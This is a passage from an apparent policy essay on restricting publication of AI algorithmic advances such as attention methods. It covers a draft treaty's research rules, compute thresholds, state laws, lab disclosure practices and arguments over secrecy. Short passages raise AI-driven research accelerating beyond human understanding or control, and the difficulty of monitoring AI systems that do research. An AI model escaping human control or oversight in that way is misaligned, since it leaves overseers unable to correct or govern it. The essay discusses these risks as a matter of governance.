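If efficiency improves tenfold each year, as Epoch AI estimates, it would take only two years. These times could be too short if the most important efficiency gains are larger at larger scale, as earlier evidence suggests.

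The limits on hardware would weaken in the same way. The treaty would let people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. At 400 trillion FLOPs per second each, 16 processors would take five years to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOPs. If better methods cut the computation tenfold, the run would take six months.

For this reason, Article VIII restricts research as well as hardware. It covers better training methods for general-purpose AI that would greatly raise capabilities or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required to develop such systems". An international body would classify each kind of restricted research as either banned or controlled, meaning governments would monitor it. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

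Whether the treaty would restrict research on attention depends on the method and on how the international body interprets the article. DeepSeek's sparse attention would be an obvious candidate for restriction, because it lets a developer train on much longer texts with the same amount of computation. TurboQuant compresses the cache of a finished model, so the words "methods for training" might not cover it. But the notes to the article also mention algorithms for inference, the running of a finished model, and faster inference reduces the computing time needed for reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues' bounds on streaming attention are further from practical use, and a regulator could reasonably leave them alone or restrict them as a step towards a usable algorithm.

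Inspectors would also check that monitored training runs used only approved methods, for example those on a list. Even if someone illegally published a faster form of attention, nobody could use it in a monitored run without approval.

Governments would enforce the research rules by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, protecting whistleblowers and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are essential. They admit that small projects would be hard to detect. This is a serious weakness in applying the rules to attention theory, because a few mathematicians can prove a theorem without special hardware.

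The draft has another weakness, which AI progress has created. The draft focuses on training because models in August 2025 did not seem able to do much to advance AI research themselves, but AI systems now do much of the research at leading labs. A government that wanted to stop algorithmic progress would have to monitor the work of those systems as well as that of people, which Scher and colleagues expected to be much harder.

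The draft has some legal precedents:

- Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, some information about nuclear weapons is secret in the United States from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen.
- American export rules treated cryptography as a military technology until 1996.
- The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government stop inventors from disclosing or using what they have invented.
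- In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California voluntarily agreed not to perform certain dangerous experiments with DNA.

Courts have still not settled whether the nuclear rule violates the right to free speech, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it.

No government has adopted the treaty, and Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for it didn't yet exist. MIRI was still promoting the draft in May 2026 (*Summary*, 2026).

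### Pacing proposals and state laws

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which Clark reproduces in full. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They warned that AI research done by AI could accelerate beyond human understanding or control, but they proposed no rule about algorithms or publication.

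OpenAI has proposed that labs limit their progress partly by pretraining loss, which would affect algorithms indirectly. A lab that lowered its loss with better attention would use up part of its allowance, just as if it had bought more processors. But a method that only makes reinforcement learning faster would leave the loss unchanged, so it would not count toward that limit.

The state laws regulate companies and their models rather than research methods. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires frameworks and incident reports. The Illinois law adds annual independent audits from 2028. None of these laws stops researchers from publishing an attention method or requires companies to disclose one. SB 53 also lets companies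 remove trade secrets from what they publish.

Efficiency still affects how well these laws work. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer. As methods improve, more of the strongest models could fall outside the definition unless legislators lower the threshold or measure capability instead.

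### Who publishes attention designs now

Commercial interest influences what attention researchers disclose more than any of the safety rules do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reveal little about the attention mechanisms in their best models, so outsiders have to guess how they work from prices and long-context scores.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have published their designs in detail, often with the models' weights. MiniMax explained why it gave up linear attention for a time, which let other developers learn from an expensive failure. These companies trail the leaders, so they have less to lose by publishing, and openness may help them attract users and staff.

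A voluntary rule among safety-minded researchers in the United States and Europe would have no effect on most of the important attention designs, because the closed labs already withhold theirs and the Chinese companies have no reason to follow it. The rule would mainly affect universities and small companies.

### Objections to secrecy, and replies

One of the main arguments against restricting publication is that secrecy could increase the lead of the companies most likely to build dangerous systems first. If universities stopped publishing attention research, a leading lab would lose one source of ideas but still have its own researchers and AI systems. A small developer that relies on public papers would lose much more.

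People who want to slow AI down can reply that a larger lead would leave fewer developers able to build a system as dangerous as the leader's. A lab that feels secure in its lead might also take more time over safety, though competition among the current leaders gives little reason to expect this. Scher and colleagues answer instead that their treaty would restrict the leading labs too. They also consider superintelligence itself a far greater threat to the distribution of power, since it could leave one to ten people in control.

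Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check claims and follow progress. If Google hadn't published TurboQuant, Red Hat couldn't have shown that its 3-bit version fails on difficult reasoning. Regulators who set limits on training compute need to know how fast efficiency is improving, and they can't learn this from public papers if the best methods are secret. A commenter in the interpretability debate similarly argued that tools improve when thousands of people use them, complain and make small changes.

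A lab can partly solve this problem by showing its methods to a regulator or evaluator without publishing them. Scher and colleagues would require this for controlled research. Similarly, in its 2026 assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, METR saw evidence that Anthropic redacted from the published report. Confidential access helps the evaluator, but other researchers have to take the evaluator's conclusions on trust.

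The last objection is that holding back a paper achieves nothing if someone else publishes the same method. DeepSeek and Moonshot, for example, released similar methods on the same day. Conjecture responds in its policy, "Functional Decision Theory. Don't mess it up for everyone." Functional decision theory is an account of rational choice in which a person decides as if also deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. If many researchers would publish only because they expect the others to, they could all hold back together.

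That reply works best when the researchers who might find a method share the same concerns. It is weak for a company that wants the method for its next product. Scher and colleagues accept that even governments face this difficulty. They estimate that if the United States stopped AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so they want a treaty that binds both countries.
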